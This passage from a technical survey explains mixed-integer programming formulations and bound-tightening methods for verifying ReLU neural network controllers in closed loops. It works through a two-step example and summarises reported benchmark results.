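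The relaxed output can therefore be too large but never too small. Its effect on the next layer depends on the sign of the outgoing weight. In the two-step example, the controller ReLU has an outgoing weight of −0.5. At x₀ = 0 the real controller applies zero action, but with L = −1 and U = 1 the relaxed one may apply any action between −0.25 and 0.

A ReLU can also be encoded without big-M constants. Grimstad and Andersson mention the product constraint y·s = 0 and indicator constraints, which impose y ≤ 0 if δ = 0 and s ≤ 0 if δ = 1. They add that these versions tend to produce very hard problems for current solvers.

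### Root bounds in the two-step example

The question in the example was whether x₂ can be 0.3 or more when x₀ lies between −1 and 1. We find the root bounds by maximising each state over the linear relaxation.

The input to the first dynamics ReLU is x₀ − 0.5p₀ + 0.5. Since p₀ is at least x₀ and at least 0, this input is largest at x₀ = p₀ = 1, where it equals 1. The top side of the triangle limits q₀ to at most U(1 − L)/(U − L), and x₁ is q₀ − 0.5. By the same argument, the largest input at the next step is 0.5x₁ + 0.5. The table gives the results for three choices of constants: 100 everywhere (L = −100, U = 100), the interval bounds computed earlier, and the exact ranges.

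| Constants | Limit on q₀ | Bound on x₁ | Largest input at step 1 | Limit on q₁ | Bound on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 everywhere | 100·101/200 = 50.5 | 50 | 25.5 | 100·125.5/200 = 62.75 | 62.25 |
| Interval | 1.5·2/2.5 = 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.5·1.35/2 = 1.0125 | 0.5125 |
| Exact | 1·1.5/1.5 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With exact bounds, the input to the second dynamics ReLU lies between 0 and 0.75, so the unit is stable and q₁ equals its input. The program then has three binaries instead of four. The root bound of 0.25 is below 0.3, so solving one linear program is enough to answer the query.

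With interval bounds, the solver has to branch. Fixing γ₁ = 0 makes the relaxation infeasible, and fixing γ₁ = 1 lowers the bound on x₂ to 0.35. Branching next on γ₀ eliminates both remaining cases, for a total of five linear programs. Constants of 100 lead to the same five, because two branchings remove all the slack that matters in a loop this small. If the query is x₂ ≥ 0.6 instead, the solver can refute it at the root with interval bounds but not with constants of 100. In a program with thousands of binaries, fixing one leaves slack in all the others, so loose constants weaken the bound at almost every node of the search.

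### How slack accumulates over steps

Slack at one time step enlarges the set of states that the relaxation admits at the next. With interval bounds, the relaxation admits x₁ = 0.7, although the true maximum is 0.5. The value 0.7 is then a feasible input to the next copy of the networks, which adds more slack.

The excess in the bound on x₂ is 0.5125 − 0.25 = 0.2625, and it has two parts. The controller halves the excess of 0.2 in x₁ as it passes through the loop, so x₂ inherits 0.1. The second dynamics ReLU adds the other 0.1625, which is the height of its triangle above the true output at an input of 0.85. With big-M constants of 100, the inherited part is 24.75 and the new part is 37.25.

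Suppose the loop runs for more steps. The largest true state halves each time. Under interval constants the root bound follows

x_{t+1} ≤ 0.375x_t + 0.25

from the second step on, which gives about 0.44 for x₃ and settles at 0.4. After ten steps the true maximum is below 0.001, but the root relaxation still cannot refute a state of 0.3. The bound levels off only because the loop shrinks the slack it inherits. If each step multiplied the inherited excess by a factor g greater than 1 instead, the total would grow roughly like gᵀ.

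The big-M constants can also loosen over time, because a wider range for x₁ means wider pre-activation bounds at the next step, and so larger triangles. Interval arithmetic avoids this in the example, where the upper limit on the state stays at 1, but it is less likely to do so in larger networks. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, point out that a loop unrolled over several steps is a single deep network, with skip connections carrying each state forward. Even a shallow controller then gives a very deep problem. In their experiments with a stabilising controller, approximate bounds grew exponentially with depth while the true ranges shrank.

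### Why exact bounds are not enough

For the pair (a, y), the triangle with exact L and U is the tightest possible linear relaxation because it is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over [L, U], the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

The pre-activation a is a weighted sum of several inputs, and different inputs can give the same sum. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two inputs v₁ and v₂ between 0 and 1 and a = v₁ + v₂ − 1.5. The exact bounds are L = −1.5 and U = 0.5. At v = (1, 0) the sum is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows y = 0.25.

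The point (0.5, 0.5) also has a sum of −0.5, but 0.25 is a valid relaxed output there because the point lies halfway between (0, 0), where the ReLU returns 0, and (1, 1), where it returns 0.5. The corner (1, 0) is not a mixture of other points in the square, so the convex hull over v₁, v₂ and y allows only y = 0 there. The big-M relaxation allows the same outputs at both points because it depends on the inputs only through their sum. The inequality y ≤ 0.5v₂ holds for the true ReLU everywhere in the square and removes the false output of 0.25 at (1, 0).

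The gap between the big-M relaxation and the convex hull can grow with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues consider a ReLU unit that sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ, where n is even. When half the inputs are γ and half are −γ, the hull allows only an output of 0, but the big-M relaxation allows outputs up to γn/2. So a unit fed by a wide layer can have a very loose relaxation even with the tightest valid big-M constants.

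Anderson and colleagues call a formulation ideal if δ is 0 or 1 at every corner of its relaxed region. Such a formulation also gives the convex hull over the inputs and output. If a linear program over this region has an optimum, it has one at a corner, so a problem with just one neuron would need no branching.

The big-M formulation is ideal for a unit with one input, such as the controller ReLU in the two-step example, but not for the dynamics ReLU, which has two inputs, the state and the action.

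Ideal formulations of each neuron do not guarantee an ideal formulation of the network, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. The toy function in the background section, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), is an example. Both of its ReLUs have a single input and exact bounds, so their formulations are ideal. The root bound is still 1.5, above the true maximum of 1, because the relaxation allows combinations of x and the two ReLU outputs that no mixture of real inputs could produce.

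### The extended formulation

One way to get the hull of a neuron is to give the solver separate copies of the inputs for the two phases. Let the unit compute a = w·v + b, with each input v_i between α_i and β_i. The extended formulation is

- v = v⁰ + v¹
- w·v⁰ + b(1 − δ) ≤ 0
- y = w·v¹ + bδ, y ≥ 0
- (1 − δ)α ≤ v⁰ ≤ (1 − δ)β
- δα ≤ v¹ ≤ δβ
- δ in {0, 1}.

If δ = 1, the fourth line forces v⁰ to zero, so v¹ is the whole input and y = a. If δ = 0, the fifth line forces v¹ to zero and the output is 0. For fractional δ, each part must lie within its share of the input bounds. At v = (1, 0) in the square example, this requires v¹ = (δ, 0) and y = δ − 1.5δ = −0.5δ. Since y cannot be negative, δ and y must both be 0, which rules out the false output of 0.25.

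The formulation is large because each unit needs an extra variable for every input, even after the solver uses the equation in the first line to drop one of the two copies. A layer of 100 units with 100 inputs takes 10,100 continuous variables, compared with 100 for big-M. Over twenty time steps, this one layer would need 202,000 instead of 2,000. Anderson and colleagues also report that specialists commonly observe formulations of this type doing worse than expected in simplex-based solvers. The relaxation at each node of the search tree is tighter but takes longer to solve.

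### Ideal cuts without extra variables

Anderson and colleagues get the same relaxation without the copies. Their inequalities are easy to derive from the extended formulation. Let lo_i and hi_i be the smallest and largest values of the term w_i·v_i. In the extended formulation, the part of this term that belongs to the active phase is at most hi_i·δ. It is also at most w_i·v_i − lo_i(1 − δ), because the inactive part is at least lo_i(1 − δ). The output y is the sum of the active parts plus bδ, so choosing one of the two limits for each input gives a valid upper limit on y. For every subset I of the inputs,

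y ≤ bδ + Σ_{i in I} (w_i·v_i − lo_i(1 − δ)) + Σ_{i not in I} hi_i·δ.

This inequality reduces to the big-M constraint y ≤ Uδ when I is empty, and to y ≤ a − L(1 − δ) when I contains every input. The other subsets give the inequalities that big-M lacks. Anderson and colleagues prove that the whole family, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a, is ideal when each input ranges over its own interval. They also show that none of the inequalities is redundant if the unit is unstable.

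A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities, more than a million for n = 20, so the solver adds them only as needed. It starts by solving the relaxation of the big-M formulation, then looks for an inequality that the solution violates, a step called separation. The most violated inequality uses the smaller of the two limits for each input, so finding it takes one comparison per input. The solver adds this inequality as a cutting plane, or cut, which removes fractional solutions but no true ones, and solves again.

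The dynamics ReLU at step 0 of the running example can be tightened this way. With interval bounds, the relaxation reached its maximum at x₀ = 1, u₀ = −0.5, γ₀ = 0.8 and q₀ = 1.2. For the state, hi·γ₀ is 0.8 and the other limit is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the smaller is 0.8. For the action, hi·γ₀ is 0 and the other limit is −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. Adding 0.5γ₀ = 0.4 gives an upper limit of 0.8, which q₀ = 1.2 violates. The corresponding cut is

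q₀ ≤ u₀ + 0.5 + γ₀.

Adding it to the big-M constraint q₀ ≤ x₀ + u₀ + 1.5 − γ₀ gives 2q₀ ≤ x₀ + 2u₀ + 2. Since 2u₀ = −p₀ ≤ −x₀, it follows that q₀ ≤ 1. This one cut lowers the bound on x₁ from 0.7 to its true value of 0.5 without changing the constants.

Cuts help less at the second step. If the solver keeps the interval bounds and adds every useful cut for both dynamics ReLUs, the root bound on x₂ is 5/12 (about 0.417), which is better than 0.5125 but still above 0.3. The cuts are ideal relative to the box of input bounds, but that box still allows x₁ to reach 1. Exact bounds gave 0.25 without any cuts, so tightening the bounds helps more than adding cuts in this example.

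Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on handwritten-digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs. In each of 100 problems, the solver had to determine whether a small change to an image could make the network score a particular wrong digit above the correct one. The big-M formulation with the solver's general-purpose cuts took 1,233 seconds on average and failed to finish 79 problems within half an hour. Replacing those cuts with the new ones reduced the average to 174 seconds. The extended formulation averaged 890 seconds, and big-M without cuts finished none of the problems.

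On a second network, trained to have smaller weights, the input bounds made 73% of the ReLUs stable, compared with 28% on the first. Solving took an average of 9 seconds with the new cuts, 435 seconds with plain big-M and 1,120 seconds with the extended formulation. The extended formulation took longer than it did on the first, harder network, which suggests that it gains little from a simpler network.

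They also derive similar formulations for a clipped ReLU. This could be useful in control, because an action limit could then be encoded as a single unit with its own tight relaxation instead of two ReLUs in sequence.

### Partitions between big-M and the hull

Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, look for a compromise on size. They divide a unit's inputs into N groups and split each group's total, instead of each input, between the two phases. Let S_k be the sum of the terms w_i·v_i in group k, with smallest and largest values lo_k and hi_k, and let c_k be the active part of S_k. With δ = 1 for an active unit, the constraints are

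- y = c₁ + … + c_N + bδ, y ≥ 0
- (S₁ − c₁) + … + (S_N − c_N) + b(1 − δ) ≤ 0
- δ·lo_k ≤ c_k ≤ δ·hi_k for every k
- (1 − δ)·lo_k ≤ S_k − c_k ≤ (1 − δ)·hi_k for every k
- δ in {0, 1}.

With N groups, each unit needs N extra variables. One group gives the same relaxation as big-M, and one group per input gives the convex hull. In between, the formulation is equivalent to choosing in advance the 2ᴺ inequalities from Anderson and colleagues' family that treat each group as a block. Splitting a group always tightens the relaxation. The dynamics ReLU in the running example has only two inputs, so two groups give its hull. For a unit with 100 inputs, two groups give only a few of the inequalities that define the hull.

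Tsay and colleagues sort the weights and group similar ones, so that all the inputs in a group have a comparable effect. Suppose the weights are 1, 1, 100 and 100 and every input lies between 0 and 1. Pairing each small weight with a large one would give constraints in which the small terms have little effect. In Tsay and colleagues' tests, random or deliberately uneven groups did worse as N increased, and with tightened bounds they did worse than plain big-M.

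The groups can also capture dependencies between inputs if lo_k and hi_k come from optimisation over the earlier layers, because the bounds then reflect combinations of inputs that occur together. In a closed loop, the controller makes the action depend on the state, and interval arithmetic ignores this dependency.

Across their tests on image classifiers, Tsay and colleagues solved 25% more problems within an hour with the grouped encoding than with big-M, and solved problems took less than half as long on average. The best number of groups, N, varied. In one set of 100 problems on digit images, big-M solved 38, two groups solved 59 and four groups solved 48. In one of the harder sets of colour images, big-M solved 40, two groups 72 and four groups only 35. On an easy set, where all three solved every problem, four groups took 84 seconds on average and big-M took 58. Easy problems have small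 search trees, so a tighter relaxation cannot remove enough nodes to make up for the extra time spent on each one.

The ideal cuts can also be added to a partitioned formulation, but finding them and keeping them in the model takes time. Tsay and colleagues varied how often the solver added cuts and found that some frequencies helped. Partitioned formulations still outperformed the best big-M runs with cuts, and often did as well without cuts as with them.

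Big-M is the most common formulation in the literature, according to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026). *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity. Some researchers now change the network instead of the formulation, rewriting a trained network as an equivalent one with smaller big-M constants or fewer binaries. *Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* cites 2026 work by Plate and colleagues among these methods.

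### Cuts learned during the search

All the cuts so far concern one neuron at a time, so they cannot remove the slack that comes from combining neurons. Zhou and colleagues obtain cuts that link several neurons from the search itself. When branch and bound discards a branch, it has proved that a certain combination of active and inactive ReLUs cannot occur in a violation. Ordinary branch and bound then forgets this, but Zhou and colleagues turn it into a constraint. If the branch fixed the units in a set P as active and those in a set Q as inactive, the constraint is

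Σ_{i in P} δ_i − Σ_{i in Q} δ_i ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of units in P. For example, if the solver has ruled out that units 1 and 3 are both inactive, then δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

In this raw form, the cut is useless in the tree that produced it, because every other branch already differs from the discarded one in at least one unit and so satisfies the constraint. Zhou and colleagues therefore try to shorten the cut by dropping the units that seem to have contributed least to the bound and checking whether the remaining ones still suffice for the proof. Before the main search, they also grow several small trees with different branching orders, because a cut from one tree can remove branches in another.

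In the running example with interval bounds, the solver discarded the branch with γ₁ = 1 and γ₀ = 0, which gives the cut γ₁ ≤ γ₀. This cut can be shortened because γ₀ = 0 alone refutes the query. It forces x₁ = −0.5, and the relaxed bound on x₂ is then −0.125. The shortened cut, γ₀ ≥ 1, fixes γ₀ to 1 throughout the tree.

Zhou and colleagues compute the bounds for each branch by propagating linear inequalities through the network on a graphics processor, without a linear programming solver. This lets them handle image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, for which a conventional mixed-integer solver produces cuts too slowly or not at all. On two such benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition, the new cuts raised the number of verified cases from 119 to 125 and from 135 to 140. The gain was larger on one smaller network, where the verified share rose from 47.5% to 54.5%.

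### Tests on multi-step loops

Anderson, Tsay, Zhou and their colleagues all ran their experiments on image classifiers, where the program contains one network and the inputs vary only slightly around a given image. Full-horizon programs repeat the same networks many times and can have wide state ranges, so the reported speed-ups may not carry over to them.

Sosnin and Tsay tested partitioned relaxations for computing bounds in a four-step control loop. The plant was an exact linear system with four state variables, and the controllers were ReLU networks. They measured the relaxation gap, the percentage by which the relaxed optimum differs from the true one. For controllers with six layers of ten ReLUs, the average gap was 5,016% when the bounds came from the big-M relaxation, 4,168% when they came from a partition into two groups, and 3,134% with four groups. For controllers with a single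 layer of 60 ReLUs, the average gaps were 293%, 236% and 195%, respectively.

With four groups, the solver finished 96 of the 100 deep problems within an hour, compared with 86 for big-M. On the single-layer controllers, computing the bounds took 33 seconds longer and the main solve was only 14 seconds shorter, so using four groups saves time overall only if the analyst reuses the bounds for several queries. Even the best of these relaxations left a gap of more than 3,000% after four steps of the deep controller, and this loop had no dynamics network. A learned dynamics model would add its own unstable ReLUs, and their slack, at every step.

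## Experiments on computing bounds before the solve

With exact bounds on every ReLU input, a solver would settle many queries with little or no branching, but computing those bounds can take longer than the search they replace. An analyst therefore has to decide how long to spend computing the bounds L and U before the main solve. The fastest method needs a few matrix multiplications, while the slowest solves two mixed-integer programs for every ReLU.

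### Propagating intervals and lines

Interval propagation, which supplied the first set of bounds in the two-step example, computes bounds one layer at a time. Suppose each input v_i of a layer lies within r_i of a midpoint μ_i. The weighted sums Wv + b then lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the input ranges for the next layer.

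This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But it treats the inputs of a layer as independent, which is why the example paired a state of 1 with an action of 0. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the resulting constants typically grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the dependencies. Its best-known version, CROWN, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line is y = αa, where the slope α is either 0 or 1. To bound a later unit, CROWN writes that unit's input as a weighted sum of earlier outputs and replaces each output by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight. It repeats this layer by layer until the expression depends only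 on the starting state, whose range is known.

In the two-step example, the input to the first dynamics ReLU is x₀ − 0.5p₀ + 0.5, where p₀ is the output of the controller ReLU. An upper bound needs the lower line p₀ ≥ αx₀, which gives

(1 − 0.5α)x₀ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5 − 0.5α.

A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1.5, which is no better than the interval bound. A slope of 1 gives the true maximum of 1, because the formula then accounts for the stronger push back that a larger state causes. The variant α-CROWN allows any slope from 0 to 1 and adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent. With the best slopes, it finds the exact range of all four ReLU inputs in the example. In larger networks, the triangle relaxations are still loose, and the gradient descent takes time.

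### Solving a program for each bound

Optimisation-based bound tightening computes each bound by solving a program of its own. Grimstad and Andersson set out a general procedure, which for a closed loop amounts to the following:

1. Compute interval bounds for every ReLU.
2. Take the ReLUs in order, from the starting state onwards. For each one, minimise and maximise its input subject to the constraints on all earlier layers and steps.
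3. Replace L and U by the results, remove the binary variable if the unit has turned out to be stable, and use the new constants for the next ReLU.

The faster version uses linear relaxations as subproblems, so its bounds include the relaxation's slack. Sosnin and Tsay note that, for the big-M relaxation, α-CROWN gives the same bounds once it has fully converged. Partitioned formulations give tighter bounds but larger linear programs. A loop of T steps needs up to 2T(N_π + N_f) linear programs, which grow from step to step. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* gives the corresponding count, two linear programs per neuron, as the reason the method scales badly to large, deep networks.

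The first controller ReLU in the example needs no linear program, because its input is x₀ itself. The other three ReLUs need two each, and the last of these six programs shows that x₂ cannot exceed 0.25, so it cannot reach the 0.3 in the query. Branching with the interval bounds gave the same answer after five linear programs, so the tighter bounds are worth the extra work only if the analyst has more queries about the same starting set.

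If the subproblems keep their binary variables, each bound is exact as long as the earlier constants are valid. Loose constants slow the solver down but don't change the bounds. But each subproblem is NP-hard in general, and the subproblem for a ReLU near the end of the horizon contains almost the whole T-step program, so it may be as hard as the original query.

### Stopping a subproblem early

Analysts therefore put a time limit on each subproblem, and the bounds remain valid if they use the solver's dual bound. When a solver maximises a ReLU's input, the dual bound is the upper limit it has proved so far for all feasible points. The solver also keeps the value of the best feasible point it has found, and the true maximum lies between the two. The dual bound is a valid U whenever the search stops, and more time can only lower it. The best feasible value can't be used as U until the gap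 between the two closes.

The toy function in the background section has a maximum of 1. A solver stopped at the root would have a dual bound of 1.5 and a feasible value of 0.5. The dual bound gives a loose but correct upper bound, U = 1.5. Setting U = 0.5 would make the program exclude values above 0.5 that the function can reach. For a lower bound, the analyst minimises the function instead and uses the proved lower limit.

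In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) use a cruder propagated bound in the occasional cases where the solver runs out of time without a dual bound.

A solver can also stop a subproblem before its time limit once the dual bound proves that the ReLU is stable. If the dual bound of a maximisation falls to zero, the ReLU is stably inactive, and if the dual bound of a minimisation rises to zero, it is stably active. Tightening the bound further would not help in either case. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) use both tests in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. They also solve the subproblems of a layer in parallel, since none depends on the results of the others.

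### Windows of a few layers

Another way to limit the computation is to keep the binaries but include only the last few layers before the ReLU being bounded. Zhao and colleagues call this a rolling horizon, but "window" is less confusing here because it spans layers, not time steps. With a window of two layers, the solver bounds layer 2 from the network's inputs, layer 3 from the bounds already found for layer 1, layer 4 from those for layer 2, and so on. Layer-wise tightening uses a window of one layer. Sosnin and Tsay state that, for networks of a fixed width, the time for layer-wise tightening grows linearly with depth, while the time for the full subproblems grows exponentially.

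A window does not capture dependencies that arise before it begins. Suppose a layer has two outputs that are always equal and range from 0 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a window that begins between the two layers allows any value from −1 to 1. Closed loops have many such dependencies because each action is a function of the state. In the two-step example, a window that contains only the dynamics ReLU treats x₀ and u₀ as independent and gives 1.5 again. Including the controller in the window gives 1.

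### Carrying bounds through the dynamics

The starting set gives the input range only for the first controller copy. The second copy receives x₁, whose range has to come from the dynamics.

In the two-step example, reusing the first copy's constants in every later copy is safe because the loop never leaves the interval [−1, 1]. If the dynamics could carry the state outside the starting set, those constants would exclude the trajectories that leave it, which are often the dangerous ones.

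A linear plant acts as one more layer without ReLUs, so Sosnin and Tsay could apply the usual bounding methods to the unrolled loop. For nonlinear dynamics, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) works on one small cell of states at a time. Over each cell, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes two affine functions that enclose the dynamics, and plain interval propagation bounds the neural networks, whose ReLUs are then encoded exactly. Interval bounds are less of a problem over a small cell because they narrow as the cell shrinks. However, the number of cells needed to cover a region grows quickly with the number of state variables, and the affine functions allow some next states that the true dynamics would not produce.

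Sometimes even the box of current states is unknown. In *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025), the plant model is a ReLU network and the interval endpoints are variables of the optimisation problem. The bounds cannot be computed beforehand, so the program encodes interval propagation as mixed-integer constraints, with extra binaries for the possible activation status of each ReLU.

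### Eight ways to bound a four-step loop

The gaps for partitioned relaxations in the previous section come from a larger experiment by Sosnin and Tsay, who tested eight bounding methods on the same linear plant, x⁺ = Ax + Bu. They trained 100 deep controllers with six layers of ten ReLUs and 100 wide ones with a single layer of 60, all to imitate MPC. For each network's training data, they ran an MPC controller with a nine-step horizon from many starting states and recorded 30,000 state-action pairs.

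In an example with a four-layer controller over three time steps, the true ranges shrink as the controller brings the state back to its set point. Only the bounds from full mixed-integer tightening shrank with them. The bounds from every other method grew exponentially, though the tighter methods' bounds grew much more slowly than interval bounds.

In the main experiment, the solver had to find how far the state could move in a randomly chosen direction after four steps. The starting set consisted of the states from which MPC can keep satisfying its constraints. The final solve was limited to one hour. The results for the deep controllers were as follows.

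| Bounding method | Relaxation gap (%) | Bounding time (s) | Final solve (s) | Solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424 | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992 | 1.35 | 933 | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302 | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Layer-wise, with binaries | 66,960 | 1.65 | 809 | 76 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 5,016 | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, two groups | 4,168 | 38 | 345 | 86 |
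| Linear programs, four groups | 3,134 | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| Full mixed-integer programs | 40 | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

The solve times are averages over the problems that all eight methods solved, so they exclude the hardest problems and make the methods with looser bounds look faster than they are.

For a single query, linear programs with four groups had the lowest total time, about 357 seconds. Full mixed-integer tightening took 1,132 seconds, nearly all of it before the final solve. But the bounds depend only on the loop and the starting set, so an analyst can reuse them across queries. For example, enclosing the reachable states in a polytope takes one query per side. At these averages, full tightening has the lowest total time for four or more queries. Its bounds also form an exact box around the reachable states, which may already be enough to prove safety.

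On the wide controllers, every method solved all 100 problems, and there was less to gain from tightening the bounds. With interval bounds, the final solve took 63 seconds on average. Tightening the bounds with big-M linear programs reduced the total to 47 seconds, including 3.6 seconds to compute the bounds. Full mixed-integer tightening took 431 seconds, and the final solve then took 7.8 seconds. The full method would need 19 queries to become faster overall than all the others.

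In the limit, α-CROWN gives the same bounds as linear programs with big-M, but after the 20 iterations that Sosnin and Tsay allowed on the deep loop, its gap was still wider than with the linear programs and it had taken seven times as long. The difference in time might change on a larger network, where a graphics processor helps more. For a single pass through a deep controller, layer-wise tightening gave output bounds as narrow as those from big-M linear programs (33.1 wide on average, against 33.4), but over four steps its gap was 13 times as large. This is likely because the state bypasses the controller on its way to the next step, and a window of one layer cannot connect the state to the action computed from it.

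Sosnin and Tsay also used the bounds to find the largest difference between a controller and the MPC scheme it imitates. This takes only one copy of the network, but the program must also include the MPC problem's optimality conditions. For the deep controllers, exact bounds took 5.5 seconds to compute and reduced the average solve time from 1,238 to 885 seconds. The solver finished 73 of the 100 problems instead of 67. They attribute the modest gain to the MPC conditions, which account for most of the difficulty and do not change with the network's bounds.

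### From a linear plant to a learned one

These results all use a linear plant, which has no ReLUs. A dynamics network would add slack from its own ReLUs at every step and require more bounds. The deep controller has 240 ReLUs over four steps, and a dynamics network of the same size would double that. Linear propagation is exact through a linear plant, but in a dynamics network it would be exact only through the linear parts, such as a residual connection. The gaps would probably be larger than in the table, and full tightening would become slow after fewer steps, but Sosnin and Tsay did not test this.

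Wu and colleagues tightened bounds for learned dynamics in HD-MILP-Plan, a planner with no controller network. Their basic encoding uses one large constant M for every ReLU. The strengthened version first bounds each state and action variable at each step by minimising and maximising it subject to all the constraints of the planning problem. These subproblems are as hard in theory as planning, so each gets a fixed time budget, and the planner keeps the best dual bounds found in that time.

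The strengthened version also adds a constraint to each ReLU. It splits every state and action variable that can take both signs into a positive part and a negative part, which costs a binary variable, and limits the ReLU's output to the sum of the terms that push it up. For example, a unit with the input 2x − 3u + 1 can output at most

2x⁺ − 3u⁻ + 1,

where x⁺ is the positive part of x, and u⁻, which is never above zero, is the negative part of u. Outputs of earlier ReLUs enter the sum if their weights are positive. A negative constant has to stay out of it. With −1 in place of +1 and both variables at zero, the limit would be −1, although the unit correctly outputs 0.

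The test covered three tasks, with a limit of one hour per problem. In Navigation, an agent crosses a square area with a slippery centre. The dynamics network for this task has two hidden layers, and the strengthened encoding cut the run time significantly. On the reservoir and heating tasks, whose networks have one hidden layer, preprocessing took more time than it saved. Wu and colleagues conclude that preprocessing helps with deeper networks. When they plotted run time against the number of variables, they found that it also saved time overall on the larger problems.

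Depth is a plausible explanation, because slack accumulates from layer to layer. But only one of the three tasks had a deeper network, and that task differs from the others in other ways too. Wu and colleagues also turned on the tighter bounds and the added constraint together, so it is unclear from the test which of them saved the time.

A planner that solves again at every step can compute bounds for each measured state or once for a whole region of states, a choice that does not arise when verifying a fixed loop. Bounds for the measured state are tighter, but the planner has to recompute them after every measurement. Bounds for a region remain valid as long as the measured state lies inside it, so the computation is spread over many solves.

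### Using the target set

The subproblems can also include the query's constraints on the end of the trajectory. Grimstad and Andersson studied this for networks that approximate an unknown function inside a larger optimisation problem, where other constraints often limit the network's output. In a closed loop, the unsafe set or the goal set provides such a constraint. The hand calculation in the two-step example used one by working backwards from x₂ ≥ 0.3. These bounds hold only for trajectories that satisfy the query, so the analyst cannot use them for a different query.

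Bounds are harder to propagate backwards through a layer than forwards. Let y be the sum of 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Lowering the upper limit of any input from 1 to 0.9 lowers the upper limit on y from 100 to 99.9. But lowering the upper limit on y doesn't narrow the range of any input until that limit falls below 1, which removes 99% of y's range, because the other 99 inputs could all be zero.

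Grimstad and Andersson tested ten random networks with 50 ReLUs each, narrowing the permitted output from the interval [−1, 1] to the single value 0. When they computed bounds with full mixed-integer subproblems, this narrowing reduced the average bound width by 24%, from 1.26 to 0.95. With linear relaxations, the width fell by less than 0.1%, and repeating the linear programs for several rounds reduced it by only 1.4%.

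Their largest test was an oil field with eight wells and two risers, the pipes that carry oil from the seabed to the platform. Ten ReLU networks modelled the flow. The pressure at the top of each riser was fixed, which fixed the outputs of the riser networks. Two versions of the problem each had 536 binary variables, one using networks with two hidden layers and the other using deeper, narrower networks.

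For the shallow version, the solver still had a gap of 7.5% after an hour with interval bounds, and 4.7% with bounds from linear programs. Full mixed-integer tightening took 613 seconds, after which the solver finished in 20 seconds. For the deep version, the solver found no feasible solution within an hour with bounds from intervals, linear programs, or mixed-integer programs that ignored the fixed outputs. Full tightening with a limit of 60 seconds per subproblem took 3,543 seconds, and the final solve took 57 seconds.

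Without the time limit, the tightening took 10,161 seconds and the solve took 5. The extra tightening would save time overall only if an operator solved variants of the problem more than 127 times with the same bounds. The limit barely affected the quality of the bounds, whose average width in the riser networks was 0.68 with it and 0.66 without.

Tighter bounds did not always help. In the shallow version, a method that relaxed the ReLUs in the later layers gave much tighter bounds than intervals but ended with a gap of 15.5%, twice the gap with intervals. A solver's path through the search tree depends on many details, so a single problem is weak evidence about any one method.

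### When the extra time pays off

Grimstad and Andersson also varied problem size more systematically. They trained networks to approximate random quadratic functions of one to six variables, then minimised the output of one network while holding the output of another at a fixed value. Each combination of size and method had five test problems, with a ten-minute limit on bounding and solving combined. Intervals gave the shortest total time with up to three variables. Linear programs were fastest with four, taking 1.7 seconds against 3.6 for intervals. Mixed-integer subproblems over the preceding layers, each limited to one second, worked best with five and six. At six variables, where each network had 160 ReLUs, this method solved all five problems, while intervals and linear programs solved two each.

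Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on larger networks. They took 85 problems from a verification competition, all about digit classifiers with 256 ReLUs in each hidden layer. Their windows covered two to five layers, depending on the depth of the network. They limited each subproblem to 30 seconds and each problem to 20 minutes in total.

| Bounding method | Unstable ReLUs | Bounding time (s) | Final solve (s) | Verified, of 85 |
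|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 3.5 | 709 | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 3.5 | 346 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 4.9 | 341 | 61 |
| Full mixed-integer programs | 102 | 121 | 81 | 79 |
| Windows | 102 | 90 | 65 | 80 |

"Verified" here includes problems in which the solver found a counterexample. The fast methods settled more problems with a short time budget, but the slower methods overtook them with a longer one. The windows took less computation than the full subproblems and left the average interval slightly narrower, at 12.4 against 12.9. In theory, a full subproblem never gives a looser bound than a window, but the full subproblems probably hit the 30-second limit more often.

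On one hard problem, windows of two layers stabilised no ReLUs in the third and fourth layers, while windows of three layers stabilised almost as many as the full subproblems. This and the poor result of layer-wise tightening over four steps both suggest that a window for a closed loop should cover at least one whole time step, including both the controller and the dynamics. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Sosnin and Tsay tried such a window.

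The bounding times in the table also depend on hardware, since Zhao and colleagues ran 512 threads in parallel. On a machine with 32 threads, bounding that took 90 seconds could take 24 minutes, longer than the whole time limit.

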